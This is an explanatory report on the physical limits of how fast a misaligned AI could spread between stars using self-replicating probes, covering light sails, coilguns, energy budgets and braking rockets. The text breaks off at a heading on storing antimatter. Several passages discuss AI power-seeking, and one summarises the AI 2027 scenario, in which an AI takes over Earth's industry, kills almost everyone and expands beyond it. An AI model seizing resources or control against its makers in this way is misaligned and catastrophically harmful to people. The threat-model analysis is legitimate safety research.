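# Physical limits on how fast a misaligned AI could spread between stars

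## What has to be estimated

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. Most research on this danger is about what such a system could do on Earth, but some is about what it could do beyond. If it controlled mines, factories and launch sites, it could also send spacecraft to other stars. If those craft could build more of themselves from local rock, the AI could keep spreading without further help from Earth. The quantities to estimate are how fast it could spread this way and how much warning anyone in its path would have.

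The usual answer is that a misaligned AI would spread at almost c, the speed of light in a vacuum (about 300,000 km per second), and arrive without warning. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks near-light-speed spacecraft are likely within a year or two of superhuman AI agents taking over invention. Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, expect an unaligned superintelligence to spread through the universe as fast as it can. Scott Aaronson (2021), in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, describes the economist Robin Hanson's model of alien civilizations, in which each grows as a sphere at nearly c and has almost reached its neighbours by the time they can see it.

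These statements describe where technology ends up without showing how they were worked out. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, complains that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become and much less about how hard particular machines are to build. One of the few detailed attempts it cites is Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how a civilization could settle every galaxy within reach.

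That paper centres on a self-replicating probe, an uncrewed craft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. (Many authors call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that construct other machines.) It would land on an asteroid or a small planet, set out solar collectors, extract materials from the rock, and build a factory to make more probes. The sender would have to provide only the first craft and its launch, because everything after that would be built from resources in the settled systems. A probe that could copy only part of itself would also be enough. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) assumes only partial copying, with local repair and scavenged parts. If each successful probe leads to two or three more, he estimates, a million to a billion installations would exist within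 a few million years.

An AI might want to spread between stars because matter and energy are useful for almost every large project. A system that wanted to answer mathematical questions could turn them into computers, and a system that cared only about its home planet could use them for defences and backup copies. Because the probes copy themselves, reaching more stars takes few of the AI's own resources beyond those for a single launch, so even a modest benefit could justify it. Armstrong and Sandberg add that a civilization with no use for distant galaxies may still settle them to stop rivals from taking them and using them against it. Such rivalry would also explain the hurry to spread, which a desire for resources alone would not.

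Philosophers dispute whether AI systems would pursue power just because it would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money would serve many of his goals but notes that he doesn't rob banks, because he cares about other things too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and he finds that the leading arguments do not. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent with randomly drawn goals and finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that it would seek power. He concludes that the idea often predicts little, because many options cannot be ranked by how much power they give, but that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that has already taken a planet's industry away from its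 owners is close to Tarsney's special case, and much of Thorstad's doubt is about whether an AI would ever get that far. Even such an AI might not expand to other stars. Ivliev reports an argument by Sergey Popov that rational AI could find galactic expansion unattractive if prestige and romance were the main reasons for it, but replies that spreading out is a sensible way to manage risk. The motive is therefore plausible but unproven, and every speed that follows assumes it.

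### Two scenes

In the first scene, the AI comes from Earth. AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025 about the near future of AI, describes a version of this in one of its two endings. A misaligned AI persuades governments to let it build a robot economy, kills almost everyone in 2030 and spreads through the solar system. By 2035 it has put trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun. Its last lines are about what lies farther out, from Alpha Centauri at four light years to the edge of the galaxy at twenty-five thousand, and in the scenario's summary the AI launches von Neumann probes. The scenario is a deliberately concrete story in which nobody is left to receive a warning.

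Warning time matters in this scenario only if people live somewhere else, either because they left before the takeover or because survivors settled another star later. This is more plausible if AI also speeds up human spaceflight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to seize offworld resources among the challenges that very fast technological progress would bring. The settlers would have the advantage of knowing which star the danger was coming from. They might also have heard by radio what had happened there, and they would be watching from a few to a few hundred light years away.

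In the second scene, another civilization built the AI long ago, and its probes reach Earth from much farther away. Hanson, Martin, McCarter and colleagues, in *Grabby Aliens*, fit a model of expanding civilizations to the date at which humanity appeared. They estimate that such civilizations arise about once per million galaxies and expand at over half the speed of light, and that humanity could meet one in roughly a billion years. AI 2027 likewise expects no aliens for fifty million light years beyond the galaxy's edge. Observers on Earth would not know where to look, and they would have to recognise the work of an unfamiliar industry. The warning time also depends heavily on the exact expansion speed, and "over half the speed of light" covers a wide range.

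Miller and Turchin raise a third possibility, that an AI could spread by signals instead of ships. A signal travels at the speed of light, but it needs a receiver at the other end that will act on it. A probe needs nobody at its destination, so the limits on probes apply whether or not the galaxy is inhabited.

### What physics fixes and what a better engineer could change

Some limits on a probe apply however intelligent its builder is. The probe cannot travel faster than light. Its mass and speed determine the kinetic energy it must be given, and to stop, it must shed all its momentum. It will also encounter gas and dust on any route. Other limits depend on the design: how small a replicator can be, how much energy the launcher wastes, how fast a braking engine expels its exhaust, and how long a factory takes to build. An AI much better at engineering than people are could improve all of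 these, but nobody knows by how much.

A few limits fall between the two groups. In *Space races*, a follow-up report on how fast a mature civilization could expand, Sandberg (2018) puts the most that molecular matter can withstand at close to the energy that holds diamond together, about 66 million joules per kilogram. This limit comes from chemical bonds, which engineering can't change. But he adds that it would no longer apply if someone found a way to build with something stronger than molecular matter.

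Exploratory engineering, a term from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, is a method for reasoning about machines that do not exist yet. Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, quotes Drexler's description of it as a study of the "timeless implications of known physical law". Armstrong and Sandberg use the term for working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and could plausibly come within the reach of future scientists. They admit that plausibility is much harder to judge than compatibility with physics, so they adopt two assumptions to separate the plausible from the merely possible. The first is that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature. Since bacteria and brains exist, this allows for self-replicators and artificial intelligence. The second is that machines can perform any task people can, including building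 more machines. Size then stops being an obstacle, because a small factory can build a larger one.

The method has had some successes. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first got to space, and Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI concedes that it chose these cases because they worked. Both men got the physics right but left the date open. Physics can likewise show what interstellar probes could do without showing when they will exist. Armstrong and Sandberg expected self-replicators and AI "over the next few millennia". Their paper therefore supports a claim about what a sufficiently advanced industry could do once it existed, but gives no support to Cotra's figure of a year or two.

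### The Armstrong and Sandberg design

In the plan, automated machines take apart the planet Mercury in about 31 years and turn the material into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors that captures much of a star's output. The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as long magnetic guns, so the probes don't have to carry fuel for departure. The probes leave at 50%, 80% or 99% of the speed of light, coast for most of the journey and brake with rockets. At its destination, each replicator builds its own swarm and sends probes to the surrounding stars.

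The plan differs from older ones mainly in its fan-out, the number of targets that one settled system launches probes at. In older plans, probes spread in short steps from star to star. Armstrong and Sandberg would launch them from a single system directly at up to four billion galaxies, so two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every star. The six hours in the paper's title is how long the whole swarm would have to power the launchers in their most energy-intensive case.

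That figure depends on the mass of the replicator, the part of the probe that must arrive intact and start building, excluding its braking equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg put it at 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms. They have no design for it and base the estimate on living things. A bacterium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram can copy itself, and the smallest acorn, at one gram, builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Data storage would add little, since a gram of diamond with two kinds of carbon atoms as its bits could hold more than all the world's data as of 2011. The comparison with an acorn is weak because an acorn falls on soil, with air and water available, while the replicator would land on bare rock. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that roots already extract minerals from difficult ground and that the replicator would also have lasers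 and a full knowledge of chemistry. This makes 30 grams conceivable but doesn't show that it is likely.

Their upper bound for the replicator's mass is 500 tonnes, based on a fusion-powered probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 with very cautious assumptions and a replication time of 500 years. This is about 17 million times the mass of the lighter replicator, and it lengthens the six hours to 11,400 years. That is short on a galactic timescale but very long for anyone trying to launch a fleet before a rival does.

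The paper was meant to show that settlement is possible, and its speeds may be too low or too high to serve as a forecast. Sandberg later called it an "existence proof" that he and Armstrong had not optimized for speed. Where they were unsure, they generally chose the option that made settlement harder, such as heavy rockets for braking. A cautious defender has to do the opposite and estimate how well the attacker's engineering might turn out. The paper's assumptions may also be too favorable to the probes on the dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets. Armstrong and Sandberg name these as the weakest parts of the design, where small changes produce huge increases in the energy and material required.

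### Four speeds and three distances

Four probe speeds cover the range in dispute. Ivliev uses the slower two, 0.01c and 0.1c, for an expansion by small, inconspicuous probes. The faster two, 0.5c and 0.99c, are the lowest and highest launch speeds in Armstrong and Sandberg.

At such speeds the school formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², begins to fail, and the correction depends on the Lorentz factor,

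γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

The Lorentz factor γ equals 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as its speed v approaches the speed of light c. The kinetic energy of a mass m is (γ − 1)mc², or (γ − 1)c² per kilogram. The classical formula, ½mv², is good enough at 0.01c, but at 0.99c it gives less than a tenth of the true value. Clocks on board also run slow by the factor γ, so a replicator travelling at 0.99c would age only about 14 years over 100 light years.

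Three distances serve as reference points. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away. A radius of 100 light years covers the local neighbourhood, which has about 10,000 target systems by Ivliev's count. The Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, is the example of travel between galaxies. The times in the table include only cruising, without stops, as measured from the launch site.

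| Probe speed | γ | Kinetic energy per kg | To Proxima Centauri | Over 100 light years | To Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 1.00005 | 4.5 × 10¹² J | 420 years | 10,000 years | 250 million years |
| 0.1c | 1.005 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J | 42 years | 1,000 years | 25 million years |
| 0.5c | 1.155 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 8.4 years | 200 years | 5 million years |
| 0.99c | 7.09 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 4.24 years | 101 years | 2.53 million years |

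One kilogram at 0.01c carries as much kinetic energy as about 1,100 tonnes of TNT, and at 0.99c as much as about 130 million tonnes. Going from 0.5c to 0.99c slightly less than doubles the speed but takes almost 40 times as much energy. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c would take three and a half times as much energy and shorten a century-long journey by only eleven months, so 0.99c is a reasonable upper limit.

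These energies are large by human standards but small compared with a star's output. Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe at 0.01c needs 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a one-square-kilometre collector near Earth receives from the Sun in nine hours. Even the 500-tonne replicator at 0.99c, without its braking equipment, has less kinetic energy than the Sun emits in a thousandth of a second. Energy alone therefore rules out none of the four speeds for an AI that controls even part of a Dyson swarm.

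The travel times also show that a probe launched later can arrive first. According to Sandberg, waiting gets a probe there sooner if the higher speed shortens the flight by more than the length of the delay. An AI that could launch a probe at 0.1c now, or at 0.5c after twenty years of further work, would reach Proxima Centauri about fourteen years sooner by waiting.

The estimate follows a probe from one launch to the next. It starts with the equipment that accelerates the probe, then covers braking, which can be harder because the probe has to carry whatever it uses to slow down. It then accounts for losses to gas, dust and radiation on the way, and for the replication time, the interval between a probe's arrival and the launch of its successors. Travel time and replication time together determine the front speed, the average speed at which the edge of the settled region moves outward. Comparing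 the front speed with the speed of light gives the warning time, from the first visible sign of the expansion to the arrival of its first probe. The usable part of that time depends on what telescopes can detect and what a defender can build before the probes arrive. Astronomers have seen no such expansion so far, which offers a check on the whole calculation.

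## Reaching speed: ways to launch a probe and their energy cost

Most of the fuel a rocket burns early goes into accelerating the fuel it will burn later, so its final speed grows only with the logarithm of its starting mass. *The Economics of Interstellar Flight* (Lubin and Cohen, 2021) gives the extreme case of a rocket that burns the mass of the entire universe as chemical fuel to push a single proton. It would reach about 170 times its exhaust speed, or 300 to 600 km per second with ordinary engines. The slowest of the four probe speeds, 0.01c, is five times the top of that range.

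Nuclear and antimatter engines do better because their exhaust is faster. Armstrong and Sandberg put the exhaust speed at about 0.04c for fission, 0.08c for fusion and 0.57c for antimatter, if 95% of the rocket is fuel. Their probes use these engines only to brake, because a probe that also launched itself would need extra fuel to accelerate its braking fuel. For a 30-gram replicator travelling at 0.5c, a fusion rocket needs 20 kg to stop, but about 14 tonnes to start and stop. An antimatter rocket could do both at 0.99c with about 340 kg. Roughly half of that would be antimatter, and Lubin and Cohen see no current way to build an engine that runs on it. They also conclude that fission and fusion engines cannot reach relativistic speeds, but Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that this depends on how much fuel is practical to carry.

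A fixed launcher avoids the problem because the power plant stays at home.

### Light sails

In the most developed kind of launcher, a laser shines on a thin mirror, or sail, attached to the probe. Light carries momentum, and each photon that bounces straight back gives the sail about twice the photon's momentum. A beam of power P therefore pushes a slow, perfectly reflective sail with a force of 2P/c, where c is the speed of light. A gigawatt beam produces less than 7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object, so the sail has to be extremely light and the beam extremely powerful.

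A slow sail also wastes most of the energy, because the photons leave it almost as energetic as they arrived. Conservation of energy and momentum sets the largest share of the light's energy that a perfect sail can keep by the time it reaches speed v:

η = 2(γ − 1) / (γ(1 + v/c) − 1).

The share of the laser beam's energy that becomes kinetic energy in a perfectly reflective sail is about 1% for a final speed of 0.01c, 10% for 0.1c, 42% for 0.5c and 93% for 0.99c. Bouncing the same light between launcher and sail several times would recover some of the lost energy, but *Relativistic Spacecraft Propelled by Directed Energy* (2017) finds that this is most effective for slow missions and of limited use for relativistic ones.

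Robert Forward proposed the laser-driven sail in 1962. *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* (Parkin, 2018) explains why Forward's early designs were so large. His 1984 sail was metal, which absorbs enough light to overheat above about 10 kilowatts per square metre. The sail therefore had to accelerate gently, and the laser had to stay focused on it over a very long distance. Accelerating a one-tonne sail to 0.11c would have taken three years with a 65-gigawatt laser and an optic 1,000 km across. Insulating materials absorb less than 1/100,000 as much light as metals, so a sail made from them can take a far brighter beam and finish accelerating before the beam spreads too widely.

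### Starshot's 0.2c design

Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, builds on that idea. It would send gram-scale probes past Alpha Centauri at 0.2c, without stopping. Parkin, the project's systems director, wrote a model that simulates the flight and searches for the laser power, array size and sail size that minimize the launcher's cost.

The design for a 1-gram payload uses a sail 4.1 metres across, which brings the total mass to 3.6 grams, and a ground-based laser array 2.7 km across that emits up to 200 gigawatts. The sail accelerates for nine minutes. The laser light exerts a pressure of only 40 pascals, equivalent to a moderate breeze, but the sail has so little mass that its initial acceleration is 14,900 times that of gravity on Earth. Bullets and artillery shells experience as much, but only for a fraction of a second.

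Heat limits the launch first. To keep the sail below 625 kelvin (about 350 °C), the model runs the launcher below full power for the first three minutes, holding the light on the sail at 8.7 gigawatts per square metre. The model assumes that the sail absorbs only one part in 100 million of the light. Ten times more absorption would quadruple the cost of the launcher.

After that, beam spread reduces the power reaching the sail. Light of wavelength λ from an array of diameter D cannot form a spot much narrower than λz/D at distance z. At the end of the launch, when the sail is almost 20 million km away, λz/D is nearly 8 metres, almost twice the sail's width, and less than a fifth of the laser power reaches the sail.

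Each launch uses 63 gigawatt-hours to give the probe 1.9 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, an efficiency of 2.9%. Even a perfect sail would convert only 18% of the light's energy into kinetic energy while accelerating to 0.2c. The lasers also waste half of their electricity, the atmosphere blocks 30% of the beam, the sail reflects only 70% of the light that reaches it, and much of the light misses the sail. These losses add little to the total cost, because Parkin puts the launcher at $8 billion and the electricity for each launch at $6 million. Electricity for a thousand launches would therefore cost less than the launcher. He suggests sending sails past every target star every few weeks. For an AI that wants a high fan-out, the ability to launch many probes cheaply is the most useful property of a fixed launcher.

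Higher speeds are possible but expensive. At 0.99c, the model needs an array about 120 km across, 320 terawatts of laser power and 1,400 times the money, all for the same 1-gram payload. (The paper lists 0.9c at only 14 times the baseline cost, which is probably a misprint. At its own prices, the optics and lasers for that speed would cost about 90 times the baseline.)

The cost rises so steeply partly because a sail at 0.99c is moving away from the launcher almost as fast as the light that pushes it. In the sail's own frame, the beam has 14 times its original wavelength and 1/199 of its original power. The model assumes the sail reflects equally well throughout the acceleration, but thin patterned mirrors work best near one wavelength. Parkin expects even the 20% shift at 0.2c to lower the average reflectance. The estimate for 0.99c is therefore optimistic, unless the launcher can shorten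 its wavelength as the sail speeds up.

### Sail experiments and the state of the project

No experiment has come close to launching a probe. The review *Photonic Lightsails* (2025) describes early tests in which a 150-kilowatt laser pushed carbon foils along a guide wire. It also describes a more recent experiment that used a silicon nitride membrane 50 nanometres thick and could measure forces as small as 70 femtonewtons (70 million-billionths of a newton). The beam in that experiment was about 9,000 times weaker than Starshot's would be.

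*High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (Norder, Keşkekler and Norte, 2026) describes the strongest test so far, done at Delft. The team made a silicon nitride mirror 2 millimetres wide and 200 nanometres thick, hung it on thin tethers above a silicon chip and shone a laser on it. At 210 watts, the mirror moved 1.75 micrometres within about 50 microseconds, an average acceleration of about 100 g. Earlier experiments on single-layer reflectors had resolved movements of only about 170 picometres, about a ten-thousandth of that distance. The light's intensity reached 0.3 gigawatts per square metre, about 3% of what Starshot would need.

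The mirror survived, but within milliseconds uneven heating deformed it more than the light pushed it. A difference of about 8 °C between centre and edge was enough to make it buckle. Norder and colleagues ran the test in air, which carried some of the heat away, and they expect the buckling to be substantially worse in a vacuum. They think a better design could get around the problem, since the pattern of holes in the mirror could also control how it deforms. A diamond mirror has withstood 20 gigawatts per square metre, twice Starshot's level, but it was 1,500 times thicker and sat on a water-cooled stage.

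A sail must also keep itself in the beam, because by the end of a Starshot launch light takes more than two minutes to travel to the sail and back, too long for the launcher to see it drift and correct its aim. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), James Benford, who led the project's sail team for several years, reports that small carbon cones have ridden a microwave beam stably in experiments. A simple flat mirror cannot stay centred, but a fine grating on a flat sail's surface can scatter light sideways and push the sail back towards the centre of the beam. Spinning the sail would help to keep it from collapsing.

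The laser array is further off. Benford describes about 100 million small lasers working in phase, and estimates that the design is about 100,000 times beyond the state of the art in size and power. Laboratories have combined tens of lasers this way, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. The price of laser power would also have to fall from about $100 per watt to a few cents per watt.

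Nobody is building the system now. *Scientific American* quotes an e-mail from Pete Worden, the project's executive director, saying "We have put the program on hold", and reports that most of the $100 million Milner pledged never arrived. Benford disputes that the project failed. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026), he writes that it paused in 2024 after a first phase that was meant only to look for fatal flaws, and that this phase found credible solutions to the main problems. He estimates that it cost about $25 million. But he places most of those solutions at the second of nine levels of technological readiness, which means the concept exists but experiments have yet to confirm it. Newer designs keep the same scheme. *Project Setu* (2026), for example, proposes using a 100-gigawatt array to accelerate a 2-gram probe to 0.2c.

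### Particle beams and pellets

A launcher could also push the probe with a beam of fast particles, which the probe could catch with a magnetic field. Such a beam carries more momentum per joule than light does. Laboratory accelerators already bring single particles close to c, so the difficulty is keeping the beam narrow.

Any heat in the beam makes its particles drift sideways. The physicist Geoffrey Landis proposed a beam at 45 kelvin. Hydrogen atoms at that temperature still drift at about 600 metres per second, so a beam moving at 0.2c would spread about 1,500 km to each side over the distance from the Sun to Earth. Heavier atoms would spread less. The design works only if the magnetic field can catch particles across thousands of kilometres, which *Beam Space Propulsion* calls an unsubstantiated claim.

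Pellets are one way to reduce the spread. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) describes a 1980 proposal by Clifford Singer to fire pellets of a few grams at about 0.2c into a larger vehicle. Aiming a long stream of them accurately enough is again the main difficulty. The proposal also needs a way to accelerate each pellet to 0.2c.

### Coilguns

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a coilgun, a long line of electromagnetic coils that switch on and off in turn to pull a magnetic projectile along. With superconducting coils, its efficiency could in theory approach 100%. The limit is the length of the barrel, which has to be (γ − 1)c²/a for a probe that can survive an acceleration a.

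The table uses two accelerations, Starshot's 14,900 g and a million g. *Experimental Simulation of Dust Impacts at Starflight Velocities* (Higgins, 2018) mentions a launcher that would bring a one-gram mass to 1,000 km per second within tens of kilometres, which takes roughly a million g.

| Probe speed | Barrel length at 14,900 g | Barrel length at 1 million g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 31,000 km | 460 km |
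| 0.1c | 3.1 million km | 46,000 km |
| 0.5c | 95 million km | 1.4 million km |
| 0.99c | 3.7 billion km | 56 million km |

At 14,900 g, the barrel needed to reach 0.5c would cover almost two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. A probe that could survive higher acceleration would need a shorter barrel, but nobody knows whether a replicator with a computer and manipulator arms could survive a million g. A laser would need the same distance to accelerate the probe, but no structure along the way.

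Real coilguns are far from reaching these speeds. Higgins puts their record below 1 km per second, compared with about 6 km per second for railguns, and attributes the low speed to the difficulty of switching large currents on and off. At 0.5c, a probe would pass a one-metre coil in about 7 nanoseconds. *Design and Characterization of High Efficiency Single-stage Electromagnetic Coil Guns* (2024) also describes low speed and low efficiency as coilguns' usual weaknesses. On present evidence, coilguns are a much weaker basis for a fast launch than light sails.

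### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg assume a launcher with an efficiency of one half, without choosing a specific type, and ask how much energy it would need. Their four probes differ in how they brake, which determines both their mass and speed.

The six-hour figure comes from the fusion case. A 15-tonne probe at 0.8c has a kinetic energy of 8.99 × 10²⁰ joules. Sending two probes to each of the roughly 762 million galaxies within reach at that speed takes 1.52 billion probes and 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A Dyson swarm that converts a third of this, feeding launchers that are 50% efficient, delivers 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts to the probes. At that power, supplying the energy takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

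The same method gives the energy needed to reach only the 10,000 or so nearest stars. The table uses Armstrong and Sandberg's number of probes per target, which is two for the slower probes and forty for those at 0.99c.

| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed | Kinetic energy per probe | Swarm time, all reachable galaxies | Swarm time, nearest 10,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 t | 0.5c | 4.87 × 10²⁰ J | 30 minutes | 0.15 seconds |
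| Fusion | 15 t | 0.8c | 8.99 × 10²⁰ J | 6 hours | 0.28 seconds |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 0.99c | 2.74 × 10¹⁸ J | 2.3 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| None | 1 kg | 0.99c | 5.47 × 10¹⁷ J | 24 minutes | cannot stop |

The published table lists the energy of the 1 kg probe as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, ten times the figure given here. The table is wrong, since both the formula and the paper's total require the smaller number. This probe relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down over billions of light years, so it is useless for nearby stars.

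An AI could power the local project with less than a hundred-millionth of a full Dyson swarm. At the same efficiencies, solar collectors with about twice the area of Earth's surface, placed at Earth's distance from the Sun, could gather enough energy to launch all 20,000 fission-braked probes in about 1.4 years.

The budget covers energy but leaves out most of the machinery. To finish in six hours, the launchers would have to fire about 70,000 fifteen-tonne probes every second, and the paper doesn't include the launchers' mass or the time needed to build them. The antimatter case also assumes that half of the power sent to the antimatter factory ends up stored in the fuel. The assumed launcher efficiency is too high for some lasers. A perfect sail accelerated to 0.5c turns 42% of the light's energy into kinetic energy, and Lubin and Cohen put the efficiency of current lasers at 42% too, so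 the overall efficiency would be 18%. That would only triple the energy needed, which is a small correction to a total this low.

### Heavier payloads

The mass of the replicator makes a much larger difference. For a given laser array, speed falls only with the fourth root of the payload mass. According to *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), this is because a heavier payload gets a larger sail, which can use the spreading beam over a longer distance. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022), in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft*, estimate that a 100-gigawatt array could take 1 gram to about 0.25c but 1 kg to only about 0.04c. Lubin and Cohen give about 0.01c for 100 kg. By the same rule, Armstrong and Sandberg's 500-tonne replicator, even without braking equipment, would leave at about 500 km per second and take about 2,500 years to reach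 Proxima Centauri.

Keeping the speed up would take a much larger launcher. *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable* (2016) lists a 100-terawatt beam running for several years as representative for launching a starship at 0.5c. Such a beam could bring at most 96 tonnes to that speed for each year it runs. But the 500-tonne replicator and a fission rocket to brake it would together have a mass of about 580 million tonnes.

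A full Dyson swarm could still supply this energy, since launching such probes at the nearest 10,000 stars would take about a month of its output. The collectors that could power the 30-gram version in 1.4 years would need about 23 million years to power the heavy one. An AI with a light replicator could therefore start launching at 0.5c early in its industrial growth, while one with a heavy replicator would have to build much of a Dyson swarm first or accept a lower speed.

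The lower speed saves enough energy to justify the longer trip. At 0.1c, with fusion braking, the 500-tonne replicator has a launch mass of about 1,600 tonnes and needs less kinetic energy than the 15-tonne probe in the table. At 0.5c, with the same kind of rocket, its launch mass would be about 340,000 tonnes and it would need about 6,000 times as much energy, nearly all of it to accelerate braking fuel.

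## Stopping at the destination

A launcher can be as big as its builder likes because it doesn't travel with the probe, but the probe must carry its own braking equipment. The first probe to reach a star will have no laser or coilgun there to slow it down, so it must either bring an engine and fuel or push against something at the destination, such as gas or starlight.

Some models of galactic expansion leave out the problem of stopping. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) models probes that build replicas in flight from interstellar gas, so in some runs they swing past each star without stopping. Interstellar gas is so thin that a craft with a frontal area of one square metre would meet less than a tenth of a gram of it on the way to Proxima Centauri. The probes in the model also travel at only about 0.00003c.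 At 0.01c, a star's gravity barely bends a probe's path, let alone stops the probe.

### The rocket equation

A rocket that throws a small fraction of its mass backwards at exhaust speed u gains the same fraction of u in speed. In ordinary spaceflight these gains simply add up. Close to c they do not, but a related quantity called rapidity, artanh(v/c), does. A craft that has to stop from speed v must shed a rapidity of artanh(v/c), so the ratio of its mass before braking, m₀, to its mass afterwards, m₁, is

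m₀/m₁ = exp(artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)).

Stopping at a star doubles the total rapidity change a rocket needs, which squares the mass ratio because rapidity is in the exponent. A rocket that needs a mass ratio of 100 to fly past a star therefore needs 10,000 to stop there (Bailer-Jones 2026, *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*).

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the exhaust speed, u, from the fraction of the fuel's mass, η, that the reaction turns into energy: u/c = √(2η − η²). For a rocket that is 95% fuel, this gives their figures for the change in speed, which are 0.0397c for fission, 0.0843c for fusion and 0.567c for antimatter. The table shows how much a probe must weigh before braking to deliver a 30-gram replicator. The rows from 0.5c upwards are theirs, and the same equation gives the two slower rows.

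| Probe speed | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 39 g | 34 g | 31 g |
| 0.1c | 380 g | 99 g | 36 g |
| 0.5c | 31 t | 20 kg | 79 g |
| 0.8c | 32 million t | 13.6 t | 210 g |
| 0.99c | 2.9 × 10²⁴ t | 1.3 billion t | 3.2 kg |

A fusion rocket needs a mass ratio of only 3.3 to stop from 0.1c, but about 670 from 0.5c and more than 40 trillion from 0.99c. With enough fuel to stop from 0.99c, the fission probe would outweigh Jupiter.

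### Slower exhaust

These masses depend on nearly ideal engines. For their fission figure, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the engine extracts 90% of the energy that fission could release, while current reactor designs could exceed 50%. At 50%, the probe's mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 3,500 tonnes.

Engineers have tested only one kind of nuclear rocket, which heats hydrogen in a reactor and expels it at no more than about 10 km per second. Stopping from 0.01c with that exhaust would take a mass ratio of about 10¹³⁰. Bailer-Jones describes three untested designs with faster exhaust. A fission-fragment rocket would expel the reaction products. Daedalus, a spacecraft designed in a British study in the 1970s, would ignite 250 fusion pellets per second, and a direct fusion drive would heat a propellant with a fusion reactor. The table compares the mass ratios these designs would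 need with Armstrong and Sandberg's.

| Engine | Exhaust speed | From 0.01c | From 0.1c | From 0.5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission-fragment rocket | 0.017c | 1.8 | 340 | 70 trillion |
| Daedalus | 0.033c | 1.4 | 21 | 17 million |
| Fission, Armstrong and Sandberg | 0.0397c | 1.3 | 13 | 1 million |
| Direct fusion drive | 0.05c | 1.2 | 7.4 | 59,000 |
| Fusion, Armstrong and Sandberg | 0.0843c | 1.1 | 3.3 | 670 |

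At 0.01c, the choice of engine hardly matters. At 0.1c it matters, but every design on the list could still stop a probe. At 0.5c, a fusion engine as good as Daedalus would need 510 tonnes of fuel, rather than 20 kg, to stop 30 grams.

Even Daedalus is far beyond current technology. Laser fusion experiments have released about 10,000 times less energy per pellet than it requires, and they fire one or two pellets a day. Armstrong and Sandberg's fuel, deuterium and tritium, releases most of its energy in neutrons, which a magnetic nozzle cannot steer. Deuterium and helium-3 release slightly more energy, all of it in charged particles, but they need a higher temperature to fuse. Tritium decays into helium-3 with a half-life of about 12 years, so a probe on a long flight would arrive with the better fuel.

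### Engines that do not shrink

A 30-gram replicator needs a tiny engine. If the engine makes up 5% of the rocket's mass, the engine of the fusion probe that stops from 0.1c weighs about 3.5 grams. The engine in the fission-fragment design weighs 110 tonnes, more than three times as much as the whole fission probe at 0.5c.

Fission has a more basic difficulty, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass, about 50 kg for a bare sphere of uranium-235. The fission probe would still be moving at about 0.29c when its total mass fell to 50 kg. A reflector around the fuel would lower the critical mass, but no reactor could keep running until the probe was down to 30 grams. Fusion has no critical mass, so a small fusion engine is conceivable, though that doesn't show how to build one.

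An antimatter engine needs a magnetic nozzle to direct pions, the short-lived charged particles produced when antiprotons meet protons. Keane and Zhang (2012), in *Beamed Core Antimatter Propulsion*, simulated such a nozzle and found that the best one was about 4 metres long, with a peak field of about 12 tesla. Present magnets can produce that field, which makes the design promising for large rockets. But the nozzle has to bend the pions within its own length, so one a tenth of the size would need a field ten times stronger. An earlier design with a coil 10 cm in radius needed 138 tesla, well beyond present technology.

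The field also pushes outwards on the structure that holds it. Keane and Zhang's nozzle would store about 570 million joules. A structure at the limit of molecular strength, about 66 million joules per kilogram, would need a mass of roughly 9 kg to contain that energy. A tenfold smaller nozzle would still need a structure of about 0.9 kg, while the 3.2-kg antimatter probe in the first table has only about 160 grams for its entire engine.

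A heavier replicator could carry a real engine, but the launch mass would rise in proportion to the replicator's mass. A 500-tonne replicator arriving at 0.1c with a direct fusion drive would need a launch mass of about 3,700 tonnes, which is large but not absurd. At 0.5c, it would need about 30 million tonnes.

### Storing antimatter

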